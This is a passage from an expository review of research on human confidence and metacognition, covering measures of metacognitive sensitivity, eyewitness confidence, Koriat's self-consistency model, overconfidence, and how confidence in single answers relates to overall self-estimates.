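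The ratio also rises a little when people give higher confidence ratings overall, which a pure measure of sensitivity shouldn't do. It becomes unstable when people are close to guessing, because its denominator is then near zero. Rahnev advises using tasks on which people get more than about 69% right.

The ratio also changes from day to day, which is a more serious problem for comparing individuals. Seventy people did the same letter-counting task on six days. When Rahnev calculated each person's ratio from 50 answers, the agreement between one day and another was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 400 answers it was still only 0.42. People's average confidence was much more stable, at more than 0.86 even with 50 answers. A single test can therefore show fairly well whether someone is generally confident, but it is much less reliable for telling whether she is an unusually good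 judge of her own answers. These figures come from only one dataset, however.

Rahnev warns against interpreting a ratio of 0.8 as meaning that a fifth of the information was lost between the answer and the rating, because other factors can also affect the ratio. A student who keeps changing her mind about how sure she must be to write "high" will get a lower ratio, even if she still has all the evidence she used for her answer. Mixing easy and hard questions can raise the ratio, as in the course-outline example. Rahnev still recommends the ratio as the default measure because none of the alternatives was clearly better overall.

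Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes measuring how much a rating reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Uncertainty is greatest, at 1 bit, when an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

The first student's ratings lower the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.62 for her high-confidence answers and raise it to 1 bit for the others. The weighted average is 0.78, so her ratings remove 0.10 of the original 0.88 bits. This reduction is small, even though she was right on 84% of her high-confidence answers and 50% of the others, because only a near-perfect rater would remove most of the uncertainty.

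This measure doesn't assume that evidence follows a bell curve, and it reflects finer distinctions. Someone who can tell answers with an 82% chance of being right from those with an 88% chance knows more than someone who lumps them together, and Dayan objects that the ratio normally ignores this. But the measure doesn't show whether high confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. A student who marked her wrong answers high and her right answers low could get the same number of bits as one who did the opposite, although anyone who trusted her ratings would be badly misled. The measure also depends on how hard the task is, so Dayan adds two corrected versions.

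Lucky guesses cause a further problem on multiple-choice tests. Two students who can tell exactly which answers they know may still get different areas. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. One student knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting ten right by luck. She marks only the 60 she knows as high confidence, and her area is 0.93. The other knows 20 answers and guesses 80, getting 20 right. He also marks only the answers he knows as high confidence, but his area is 0.75. He looks like a worse judge of his own knowledge because half of his right answers were lucky guesses, which he correctly marked as low confidence. A researcher who found this pattern in a class might take it as support for Kruger and Dunning's theory that people with less skill are worse at judging themselves. Asking students to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list removes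 most of the problem, since few people would then guess the right answer by chance.

### Perception, memory and general knowledge

In 2020, Rahnev, Desender and colleagues brought together 145 datasets in *The Confidence Database*, with 8,787 participants and almost 4 million decisions. Most of the datasets are about perception (89) or memory (27). The collection had grown to 171 datasets by the end of 2022, according to *Confidence response times*.

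Rahnev and colleagues tested whether 4,768 of these people were more likely to be right when they were more confident. Almost 94% were. The average strength of this relationship was 1.5 times its standard deviation between people, which is a very large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. But this figure measures how consistent the relationship is from person to person, not how well each person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A weak relationship that nearly everyone shared would also produce a large value.

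The other 6%, or 293 people, were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. About a third of them had answered fewer than 50 questions, scored below 55% or given nearly all their answers the same rating, so their results may be flukes. The remaining 197 had none of these problems. Some of their results could still be due to chance, since short tests produce noisy estimates, but some people or tasks may reliably reverse the usual pattern.

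One participant in a perception experiment showed good sensitivity. People saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second and judged whether it tilted left or right. Dayan divided this person's confidence ratings on the easiest version into high and low at the point that made them most informative. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence decisions (99%) and 440 of the other 578 (76%). Choosing the dividing line after seeing the results makes the ratings look somewhat more informative than they are, but they still provided only 0.09 of a possible 0.59 bits of information about whether each decision was right, because most low-confidence decisions were right too.

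Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 young adults four tasks, each with 40 two-option questions. One tested general knowledge, another memory for pairs of words, and a third asked which of two circles contained more dots. In the fourth, people saw a string such as 7A5N2 and had to add up the numbers while remembering the letters. Metacognitive efficiency was highest for the two memory tasks (general knowledge and word pairs), lower for the strings and lowest for the dots.

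Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that confidence in memory tasks may be accurate partly because it affects how long people search for an answer. People who feel they know the answer keep searching and are more likely to find it, while those who feel they don't know give up and are right to have little confidence in whatever they then choose. In a perception task, someone who has glimpsed some dots for less than a second has nothing left to search. The researchers also acknowledge that the signal-detection model may suit memory less well than perception, in which case some of the difference between the two would come from the measure.

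People also have some idea of whether they know an answer they can't recall. In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, Hart (1965) asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, then gave them a multiple-choice test. They recognised more of the answers they had felt they knew than of those they had felt they didn't. This is a harder test of self-knowledge than rating every answer, because it leaves out the questions people could answer straight away. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test also make a correct feeling of not knowing look like a mistake. A low score for feelings of knowing therefore doesn't mean that people judge their memories less accurately before answering than afterwards.

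Confidence can appear unrelated to accuracy, or even inversely related to it, depending on how researchers sort the answers. Polyanskaya (2023), in *I know that I know*, reanalysed an experiment in which 48 people learned short sequences of syllables, sounds or images, then said whether each test sequence was one they had learned and how sure they were. They were more confident when they were right about sequences they had learned, but for new sequences they were usually more confident when they were wrong. Polyanskaya concludes that metacognition fails when people have to judge the absence of knowledge.

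However, people were generally surer when they said "yes" than when they said "no". For a new sequence, "yes" is always wrong, so this habit alone can make people look surer of their wrong answers. When Polyanskaya analysed "yes" and "no" answers separately, right answers to spoken syllables had higher confidence in both groups. With other sounds, confidence separated right from wrong only for "yes" answers, and for written syllables there was no reliable difference. Separating the answers this way is closer to everyday use, because a person who says "no, I haven't seen this before" knows what she answered but not whether the thing is new.

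### Eyewitness confidence

In a police lineup, how well a witness's confidence tracks her accuracy can decide whether someone goes to prison. The witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. She may pick the suspect, pick a filler or say that the culprit isn't there. The police know she is wrong if she picks a filler, but they don't know whether she is right if she picks the suspect.

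*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviews experiments with staged crimes and studies of real police lineups. It concludes that when an adult witness picks the suspect with high confidence, she is very likely to be right if the police test her memory properly. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers. The officer running it must not know who the suspect is, and must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness must state her confidence immediately, at the first test of her memory.

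Confidence can be a useful guide to accuracy even when the correlation between them is modest. The correlation for our student's ratings was 0.37, yet her high-confidence answers were right 84% of the time and the others only half the time. Psychologists had long told courts that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, partly because the correlations they found were weak. But a court mostly needs to know how often confident witnesses are right, and a correlation across all witnesses doesn't measure that.

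When a witness's confidence is measured matters, because it can grow between the lineup and the trial. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied the trials of people whom eyewitnesses had misidentified and DNA tests later cleared. In more than half of these trials, witnesses who were certain in court had been unsure at first. The jury did not see this initial doubt, which was a sign that the identification might be wrong.

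Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues object in *Convicting with confidence?* that real lineups often don't meet these conditions, so courts may apply the reassuring result to witnesses it doesn't cover. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) add that the circumstances of the crime can affect the accuracy of confident identifications even when the lineup is fair. A witness who had a poor view may not lower her confidence enough to reflect it.

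The accuracy of a confident identification also depends on how often the police suspect the right person. Suppose that witnesses confidently pick the culprit from 40% of the lineups that contain him, and confidently pick an innocent suspect from 1% of those that don't. If half of all lineups contain the culprit, 98% of confident identifications are correct. If only one in ten does, the figure drops to 82%, even though the witnesses are just as good at telling the culprit from an innocent suspect. Researchers set the proportion of lineups that contain the culprit in experiments, but in real cases they have to estimate it, for example from how often witnesses choose fillers.

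Each witness usually gives only one rating, so these studies compare confident witnesses with less confident ones, whereas the student's area is based on comparing her own answers with one another. The lineup evidence therefore shows how far to trust a confident witness, but not whether that witness would know which of her memories were wrong.

### From one field to another

A person whose confidence tracks her accuracy on general knowledge questions may or may not judge what she sees as well. For years, most studies found no reliable correlation between how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy in memory and how well it did so in perception, and many psychologists concluded that people judge each with a separate ability. But Mazancieux and colleagues point out that the earlier samples had only 23 to 52 people, too few to detect a moderate correlation.

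A study of 181 people estimated efficiency in two ways. Calculating a separate ratio for each person and task gave weak correlations between tasks, ranging from 0.05 to 0.25. A statistical model that estimates everyone's efficiency together and allows for the noise in each person's results gave correlations from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly above zero.

The weak correlations are only weak evidence against a single ability, because the ratio is unreliable with so few answers. In Rahnev's data, its reliability was only 0.16 when the same people repeated the same task on another day with 50 answers. Two different tasks with 40 answers each could hardly correlate much more strongly, even if a single ability lay behind both. The stronger correlations are uncertain too. The highest, between general knowledge and dots, could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94. The researchers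 had also registered a plan to use the area under the curve, but changed to the ratio and the new model after collecting the data. They had a good reason, since the area would have mixed up sensitivity with task performance, but the change makes an independent replication more important.

The shared ability may partly be skill at noticing which questions are hard. People can see when two circles contain nearly the same number of dots, and they know that few others will have heard of an obscure actor. It is less obvious which pairs of unrelated words are hard to remember. This explanation would fit the finding that the correlation with the dots task was strongest for general knowledge and weakest for word pairs. If so, an observer could use part of the same ability to judge how likely someone else is to be right.

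Some of the ability seems to be specific to each field. Mazancieux and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the front of the brain can impair people's judgments of what they see while sparing their judgments of what they remember. People's general level of confidence also carries over between tasks, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.39, so someone who gives high ratings in a quiz tends to give them when counting dots.

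## How confidence is formed and when it misleads

A confidence rating starts with the evidence behind the answer. Fleming gives the example of someone who glimpses a faint striped patch and says whether it tilts clockwise or anticlockwise. Her eyes and brain give her a noisy measurement of the tilt, so a range of true tilts could have produced what she saw. After she answers "clockwise", her confidence should equal the probability that the true tilt is clockwise.

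Suppose the patch looks tilted 2° clockwise and the noise has a standard deviation of 4°. If she had no reason beforehand to expect one tilt more than another, she has a 69% chance of being right. If the patch looked tilted by 6° instead, the chance would be 93%.

Her confidence can predict whether she is right better than chance, even if she doesn't observe how she reached her answer, because strong evidence usually points the right way and also makes her feel sure. Suppose the patch really tilts 2° clockwise every time, and she reports high confidence whenever it looks tilted by at least 4° in either direction. Over many glimpses, she will be right on 82% of her high-confidence answers and 61% of the others.

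Fleming describes a brain-scanning study by Geurts and colleagues (2022) that supports this first step. The researchers used activity in the visual cortex to estimate how precisely a person's brain had registered the tilt of a pattern. People reported less confidence when their brain had registered the tilt less precisely, even when the pattern was the same. It is unclear whether memory works in a similar way.

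People can also get evidence about an answer after giving it. When they press the wrong button in a hurry, their brains produce a distinctive electrical signal about a tenth of a second later, before anyone tells them about the mistake. However, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) cites studies that cast doubt on whether people routinely use this late evidence when they rate their confidence.

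### Speed, ease and beliefs about oneself

Hart suggested in 1965 that an internal monitor checks whether an answer is stored in memory. Most researchers now think that people infer their confidence from cues, according to Koriat in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012). One cue is how quickly an answer comes. People are surer of quick answers, which are also more often right.

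Another cue is how much comes to mind. When people can't recall a word, they may still remember fragments of it or facts about it. Koriat found that the number of these details, whether right or wrong, predicted later recognition as well as people's feeling of knowing did. Since most of what people remember is correct, remembering more details is a good sign that they will recognize the word later.

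Cues mislead when something changes them without changing performance. People expect to remember words better if they see them in larger type, although type size has almost no effect on recall. People also overlook what they know about forgetting. In one study Koriat describes, students learning word pairs predicted about the same recall whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year.

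Beliefs about one's own ability also affect confidence in single answers. Rahnev describes an experiment in which Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) falsely told people during training that they were doing better or worse than others. This changed how confident people were in the next phase, but not how accurate they were. Making the training harder for some people had the same effect. Confidence also carries over between questions, so people are surer of an answer if the previous question was easy, even if it belonged to a different task.

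Finally, people have to turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Two students who feel equally sure may write 70% and 90%. Fleming reports that pairs of people who make decisions together soon adjust their ratings to a common scale, so that neither dominates, and that someone who wants to sway a group may overstate her confidence.

### Koriat's self-consistency model

Koriat's model explains how a person could come to feel certain of her answer to a question with two options. She draws a small sample of considerations from memory, such as facts, associations, images and hunches. Each one supports one option or the other, and she chooses the option that most of them support. Her confidence depends on how consistently they support that option. She probably doesn't count them, but she notices how much doubt she felt and how much effort and time the choice took.

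Suppose that 70% of the considerations people have about a question favour option A, and that each person samples seven and chooses the option most of them favour. By the binomial distribution, 87% of people will choose A. On average, 5.2 of the seven considerations will support the choice of those who pick A, compared with only 4.3 for those who pick B. The model therefore predicts that people who give the popular answer will be more confident than people who give the unpopular one, whether or not the popular answer is correct.

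Koriat confirmed the pattern for general knowledge, judgments of length and area, and guesses at the meaning of foreign words. It also held for social attitudes and for beliefs such as "Every problem has a solution", which researchers can't score as right or wrong. This is good evidence that confidence can vary for reasons unrelated to correctness.

The model also predicts that a person will be more confident when she gives her usual answer. Three students matched the same 84 pairs of foreign words with their English meanings on 20 occasions. All three were more confident when they gave the answer they chose more often, but only by about 2 to 6 percentage points. In a separate study, people who saw the same general-knowledge questions again repeated 95% of their more confident answers and 74% of their less confident ones.

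These results fit the model but don't prove that people sample considerations one by one. Koriat acknowledges that earlier theories could be adapted to make the same predictions. The sample of seven is also an assumption. People who had to list reasons for and against both options gave only about three per question, and Koriat supposes that many other considerations are hard to put into words.

### Questions most people get wrong

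Now suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and that 70% of people's considerations favour Sydney. It is the biggest city, is often in the news and has the famous opera house. Under Koriat's model, 87% of people will wrongly answer "Sydney". Among the most confident people, whose considerations agree at least six to one, about 99% will be wrong, compared with 82% of those with a closer split.

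If 70% of the considerations had favoured the correct answer, these figures would be reversed, and the surest people would be right 99% of the time. People form their confidence in the same way in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from the question.

Koriat, in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), tested this prediction against 16 experiments, 11 from his own laboratory and five from others. In all of them, people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on ordinary questions, and more confident in wrong answers on misleading ones. He classified the questions after seeing the results in most of the experiments, but in the five outside experiments the misleading items were defined in advance. In two of those five, people tried to recognise words from a list. On closely related words, they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, although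 they got slightly more than half of those words right. People can therefore be more confident in wrong answers even on questions that most of them answer correctly.

Koriat then gave 120 students a test in which half of the questions were ones that most people got wrong.

| | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 62 | 62 |
| Share of answers that were right | 69% | 31% |
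| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Confidence of those who were right | 72% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who were wrong | 65% | 71% |
| Area under the type 2 curve (chance = 0.50) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Across all the questions, the area was 0.52, barely above chance. Average confidence was the same for both kinds of question, so students apparently could not tell which ones were misleading. In an earlier experiment, people who could bet on their answers lost money on similar misleading questions by betting heavily on the wrong option.

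Koriat concludes that people have no general ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In his view, their confidence usually tracks accuracy only because most questions they meet, in life or in experiments, have an answer that is both popular and correct. Almost 94% of people in the Confidence Database were more confident when they were right, but if those experiments contained few misleading questions, that figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

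But a test in which half the questions mislead most people isn't typical either. When Koriat drew questions at random from a natural set, such as which of two European countries is larger, students got about 79% right and the area was 0.67. Confidence is informative for questions like these, wherever the information comes from. A sensitivity score therefore depends on both the person and the set of questions, and we can't assume that it would stay the same if the questions were chosen to target popular misconceptions.

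The model also doesn't cover people who simply know the answer. One of Koriat's participants said he knew the capital of Australia because he had lived in Canberra for most of his life. Someone like him can be confident and right on a question that misleads nearly everyone else, and Koriat suggests that such people may explain why the overall result was slightly above chance.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

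People are usually more confident when they are right, but misleading questions reverse this relationship because most people get them wrong. Researchers can also raise confidence while accuracy stays the same or falls, which Rahnev calls a confidence-accuracy dissociation. He counts well over 50 perception studies that have done this in the last 15 years, but says that the effects are often moderate and that most changes to a task raise or lower confidence and accuracy together.

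Researchers most often raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy by strengthening the evidence for every option. In one experiment, people saw two overlapping striped patterns, one tilted left and the other right, and judged which had the higher contrast. When both patterns had high contrast, people were more confident but no more accurate than when both were faint. Adding a third option that almost nobody chooses can also raise confidence, though not in every experimental design. Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex has made people less accurate but more confident.

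According to one popular explanation, people base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose and ignore the evidence against it. Strengthening the evidence for both options would then raise confidence in either choice. Rahnev tested this rule by simulating people who judge which of two circles contains more dots. The simulated people chose correctly on 83% of easy trials (100 dots against 80) and 52% of hard ones (100 against 99). Real people are less confident on the hard trials, but the rule produced high confidence on 43% of them and 27% of the easy ones, because the circle that looks fuller tends to provide more evidence when both contain many dots.

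Rahnev prefers another explanation, variance neglect, which is that people don't fully adjust for how noisy their evidence is. In the example of the striped patch, the tilt was 2° and the noise had a standard deviation of 4°. If we double both, the person will still be right 69% of the time. But if she still reports high confidence whenever the patch looks tilted by at least 4°, she will do so on 66% of trials instead of 38%. She doesn't realise that noise is now more likely to make the patch look that tilted.

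Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) found the same dissociations in artificial neural networks, where they could inspect the internal evidence directly. Stronger images produced more variable evidence, as variance neglect requires. Rahnev considers this strong support for the theory in people too, but he helped propose the theory, and human brains may process the images differently. Other results point in the opposite direction. When people judged whether a set of coloured patches was more red or more blue on average, making the colours both stronger and more varied lowered their confidence.

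Researchers also disagree about how attention affects confidence. Some studies found that attending to something raises accuracy more than confidence, and others found the reverse. The evidence is similarly mixed on whether people are overconfident about what they see at the edge of their vision. It is also uncertain whether people infer their confidence from how fast they answered. If they did, response times should change with confidence when confidence and accuracy diverge. In some studies they do, but in others they change with accuracy.

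### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The students who took Koriat's balanced test were overconfident by about 39 percentage points on the questions most people got wrong. On the other questions, they were overconfident by less than 2 points on average, and they tended to be underconfident on the easiest ones.

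Some of this overconfidence comes from how researchers choose questions. Quiz writers tend to pick surprising facts, which are often surprising because the obvious answer is wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) found strong overconfidence when they chose questions informally, but none when they drew them at random from a natural set. In similar studies, random selection has removed or greatly reduced the overconfidence.

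However, the random questions were also easier. In the two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people got 53% and 56% of the hand-picked questions right, compared with 72% and 75% of the random ones. The hard-easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence on the easier set. Researchers would need to compare random and hand-picked questions of equal difficulty to separate the two explanations.

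Random error in the ratings also contributes, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994. It can make the student look overconfident or underconfident even when she judges her own knowledge correctly. On a question with two options, the lowest sensible rating is 50%. If she is purely guessing, and error makes her write 50% half the time and 60% the other half, her average is 55%, so she looks overconfident by 5 points. When she is certain and right, error can only lower her rating. If she writes 100% half the time and 90% the other half, she looks underconfident by 5 points.

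Noise in confidence ratings can also mislead researchers who sort answers by confidence. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of being right on every question but randomly reports 60%, 70% or 80% confidence. She will look overconfident on the answers she rated 80% and underconfident on those she rated 60%, although her average confidence matches her accuracy.

Errors of this size can't explain a gap of 39 points. Koriat's explanation is more convincing for misleading questions, because considerations that agree make people confident whether or not they are correct. Selection explains why a test contains so many of these questions, but people are just as wrong about each one however the questions were chosen.

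### Listing reasons against an answer

If people are overconfident because they have mostly thought of reasons in favour of their answer, looking for reasons against it should reduce their overconfidence. Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1980 by asking people to write down reasons before they rated their confidence. People who wrote a reason against their chosen answer became better calibrated, while writing a reason in favour made no difference. This suggests that people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

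A student who has chosen Sydney as Australia's capital might remember that the capitals of the United States and Canada aren't their largest cities. That should lower her confidence, and it may change her answer. But a student who has chosen Canberra can also find a reason to doubt her answer, such as that she has never seen the city in the news. If both lower their ratings by the same amount, their average confidence may come closer to their accuracy, but the ratings will be no better at showing who is right. On easy questions, where people are already underconfident, lowering the ratings would make calibration worse.

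In a later study, Koriat and colleagues found that people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who had to list only one, even though four reasons should make a stronger case. Four reasons are harder to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the answer was doubtful. Asking for a long list of reasons against an answer could also backfire, since someone who struggles to think of a fourth objection may decide that she was right after all.

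## Confidence in single answers compared with overall self-estimates

People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their overall ratings of themselves are only weakly related to their performance. This may seem odd, because a student could estimate her total score by adding up her confidence in each answer. If she answers forty questions with an average confidence of 75%, she should expect to get 30 right. Most studies measure only one of these two kinds of judgment, in different people and on different tests, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. A few have measured both in the same people.

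### Deferring questions and estimating the total

Eva and Regehr (2010), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, distinguish self-assessment, an overall judgment of one's ability, from self-monitoring, the moment-by-moment awareness of whether one knows enough to deal with the case at hand. They are interested in doctors, whose profession expects them to find their own weaknesses and take courses to correct them, but they tested the distinction on college students with general-knowledge questions.

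The researchers told the students to answer a question only if they felt confident, and otherwise to defer it. Afterwards the students gave their best guess on the deferred questions, so the researchers could check whether they had been right to hold back. The students also estimated how many questions they would get right, or had got right.

The students' overall estimates correlated poorly with their actual scores. The same students were much better at judging individual questions. They were more likely to defer questions they would get wrong, and when they did answer, they took longer over wrong answers than right ones. In an earlier study with this method, Eva and Regehr also let people choose the order in which they tackled different subjects, and the order they chose matched their accuracy in each.

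Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012), in *Influences on medical students’ self‐regulated learning after test completion*, gave 67 medical students a multiple-choice test with the same option to defer. The students were right on 71% of the questions they attempted and 40% of those they deferred. Their confidence averaged 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones. When they saw the correct answers, they spent about twice as long on the questions they had got wrong, and paid particular attention to those that surprised them, such as questions they had chosen to attempt but got wrong.

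Response times are weaker evidence than deferring that people know when they might be wrong. A slow answer shows that people found a question hard, but not that they knew they might be wrong. To defer a question, they have to judge whether they know the answer. Fraundorf and colleagues describe similar experiments in which people lost money for wrong answers but not for withheld ones. When the researchers later made them answer every question, people were much less likely to be right on those where they had withheld an answer.

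Canada's medical licensing exam provides evidence from a test with far more at stake. Its multiple-choice part has 196 questions with five options each. The computer records how long candidates spend on each question, whether they flag it to come back to, and whether they change their answer. The records of 3,597 candidates show the same pattern:

| | First answer wrong | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
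| Average time spent | 68.3 seconds | 56.5 seconds |
| Questions flagged | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Answers changed | 24.0% | 8.4% |

With so many candidates, chance can't explain these differences. But the candidates left 90% of their wrong answers unflagged and kept about three-quarters of them. Some may have doubted an answer and kept it because no other option looked better. Others may have flagged questions as an exam technique, for example to save long ones for the end. Candidates didn't have to estimate their total score, so the results cover only their judgments of single questions.

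### How people build an overall estimate

Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, tested whether people use their confidence in single decisions to judge how well they are doing overall. In their first experiment, 29 people repeatedly judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block mixed two tasks, marked by different colours. For instance, the blue task might be easy and the orange one hard, and people might learn whether each blue answer was correct but get no feedback on the orange ones. After 12 judgments on each task, people chose the task on which they thought they performed better, and their bonus depended on how well they did on that task. They also rated their ability on both tasks.

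People got 85% of the easy judgments and 67% of the hard ones right, and feedback made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They chose the easy task about 64% of the time when neither task came with feedback, and about 66% of the time when both did. So they could compare their performance on two tasks nearly as well without feedback.

Giving feedback on only one task distorted the comparison. When the hard task gave feedback and the easy one didn't, people chose the hard task about 64% of the time, even though they did much worse on it. Rouault and colleagues conclude that people underestimate themselves without feedback. This means they underestimate themselves relative to how they judge themselves with feedback, because a choice between two tasks can't show whether people rated one too low or the other too high.

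People might also have avoided betting on a task only because they were less sure how well they had done on it. Rouault and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also rated their ability lower on the tasks without feedback, and those ratings involved no betting.

In another experiment, 46 people rated their confidence in each judgment on the tasks without feedback. The larger the difference in average confidence between two tasks, the more likely they were to choose the one they had felt surer about. Once the researchers took confidence into account, neither accuracy nor speed helped predict the choice. This is what we would expect if people base their overall estimates on how sure they felt about each judgment, rather than on a separate record of how often they were right.

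People whose confidence was better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones also chose the easy task more often. The correlation was 0.35, but with 46 people the true value could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.58. Rouault and colleagues measured confidence without changing it, so something else could have affected both the ratings and the choice.

A belief about one's overall ability can also change one's confidence in single answers, as Van Marcke showed by giving people false reports about how they compared with others. A student who comes to believe that she is bad at geography may feel less sure of each answer, which then seems to confirm her belief. Rouault and colleagues suggest that people who carry low estimates from one task to another may end up with low self-esteem and persistent low mood.

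Practice without feedback may not correct these estimates. A second experiment, with 29 new people, varied the number of judgments per task from 2 to 10. When people got feedback on both tasks, they got better at telling the easy task from the hard one as the number of judgments increased. Without feedback, they showed no detectable improvement, though ten judgments is very little practice. Doctors can work for years without such feedback because, as Fraundorf and colleagues point out, they often never hear about a wrong diagnosis if the patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or dies.

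### Accurate totals from overconfident answers

A 1991 study by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting found a pattern that seems to contradict Eva and Regehr's. Its participants were overconfident about individual answers to hand-picked questions, but they estimated fairly accurately how many they had got right. For example, a student might get 27 of 50 two-option questions right. Her average confidence of 70% would imply 35 correct answers, but she would estimate her total at about 27.

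Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain this by saying that people use different knowledge to answer the two questions. To decide which of two cities is larger, the student might use a cue, such as which has the better-known football team. Her confidence reflects how often that cue has worked for her. Hand-picked questions include many cases where the cue fails, so she is overconfident. When she estimates her total, she thinks of how she usually does on quizzes, and she knows that their answers often surprise her.

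Sharma (2011) considers the same theory in physics teaching, where questions often target common misconceptions. Everyday experience suggests that heavy things fall faster, so a student who relies on it will be confident and wrong. The theory predicts that her confidence will be badly calibrated on such questions. She may still estimate her total score accurately if she remembers how she did on earlier physics tests.

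An accurate total can also come from two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the student feels 90% sure of 26 of her answers and guesses the other 24. Because many of the questions are misleading, she gets only 15 of the 26 right, and she gets half of her guesses right by luck:

15 + 12 = 27

If she estimates her total by counting the answers she felt sure of, she will say 26. This is almost exactly right, but only because she forgot that some of her guesses would be correct, which offset her overconfidence about the answers she felt sure of.

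The two findings are compatible. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared the average estimate with the average score, while Eva and Regehr looked at whether people with higher estimates had higher scores. If everyone in a class estimates 27 and the scores range from 19 to 35 with an average of 27, the average estimate is correct, but no one could tell from the estimates who did best.

### Why sorting answers doesn't rank people

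Studies of confidence usually test whether a person gives higher ratings to her right answers than to her wrong ones, while studies of self-ranking test whether people who rate themselves higher perform better than other people. People can be good at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones even if those who rate themselves higher perform no better than others.

Suppose that Ana and Ben take the same 100-question test and rate every answer.

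| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 80% | 50% |
| Average confidence when right | 80% | 85% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 55% | 65% |
| Average confidence overall | 75% | 75% |

The last row follows from the others:

Ana: 0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 55 = 75

Ben: 0.50 × 85 + 0.50 × 65 = 75

Ana and Ben are both more confident when they are right, by 25 points for Ana and 20 for Ben, so both could use their ratings to decide which answers to recheck. But if they add up their ratings to estimate their totals, both will expect 75, which is 5 too low for Ana and 25 too high for Ben. A teacher who saw only their average confidence could not tell that Ana knows far more.

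Suppose a third student, Cleo, gets only 40% of her answers right, with an average confidence of 90% when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. Her overall average is 84%. She is the most confident of the three students and knows the least, even though she also tells her right answers from her wrong ones better than chance.

People's ratings can also rank them correctly when they can't tell which of their answers are wrong. If Ana had written 80% beside every answer and Ben had written 50%, their ratings would have ranked them correctly and predicted their totals exactly, but neither would have had any idea which of their answers were wrong. A study can therefore find good sensitivity and poor self-ranking in the same people without contradiction, because the two results don't constrain each other.

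How often real people resemble Ana and Ben depends on how much general confidence varies between people for reasons other than knowledge, and it seems to vary a good deal. Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002), in *The role of individual differences in the accuracy of confidence judgments*, gave 520 people many ability tests and found that differences in overconfidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. They suggest that a general trait may be responsible. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025), a preregistered study of perception and memory, also found that people who were overconfident in one field tended to be overconfident in others, even after allowing for cognitive ability. It estimates that up to 15–20% of the variation in metacognition is shared between fields, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. Surprisingly, the link was weakest between the two most similar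 tests, which asked about nutrition and the world economy.

Such habits explain how a person could make a hundred reasonably informative judgments and still get the total wrong. Adding up many ratings removes most of the random error, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove a tendency to rate everything 15 points too high.

The Canadian exam provides a real example in which an indicator works within people but points the other way between them. Candidates flagged a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a flag was a sign that an answer might be wrong. If the same held between candidates, those who flagged the most questions would have been the weakest. In fact they were the strongest:

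| Result in the exam | Questions flagged | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the pass mark | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| Near the pass mark | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Clearly below the pass mark | 4.2% | 14.4% |

The pattern was the same on the questions that didn't adapt to the candidate, so it probably didn't arise because the exam gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well. Stronger candidates may have had more time to spare or a better technique.

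The stronger candidates were also more selective, with a larger gap between how often they flagged wrong answers and right ones. Kruger and Dunning's theory could explain this difference, but so could lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which can make weaker candidates look less selective.

### Comparing like with like

We can compare the two kinds of report by counting how often each puts a pair in the right order. On Koriat's randomly drawn questions, students were more confident in the right answer in about 67% of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer, counting ties as half. For overall self-ratings, the average correlation of 0.29 corresponds to putting about 59% of pairs of people in the right order.

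By this measure, confidence in single answers is slightly more accurate than overall self-estimates, but the ranges overlap. In Koriat's test with many misleading questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while people's ratings of their competence in a language put about 72% of pairs in the right order.

Counting pairs doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. Two people may be too close in ability for anyone to be expected to order them correctly, whereas every right–wrong pair contains one answer that is definitely right. But lucky guesses make the answers harder to sort.

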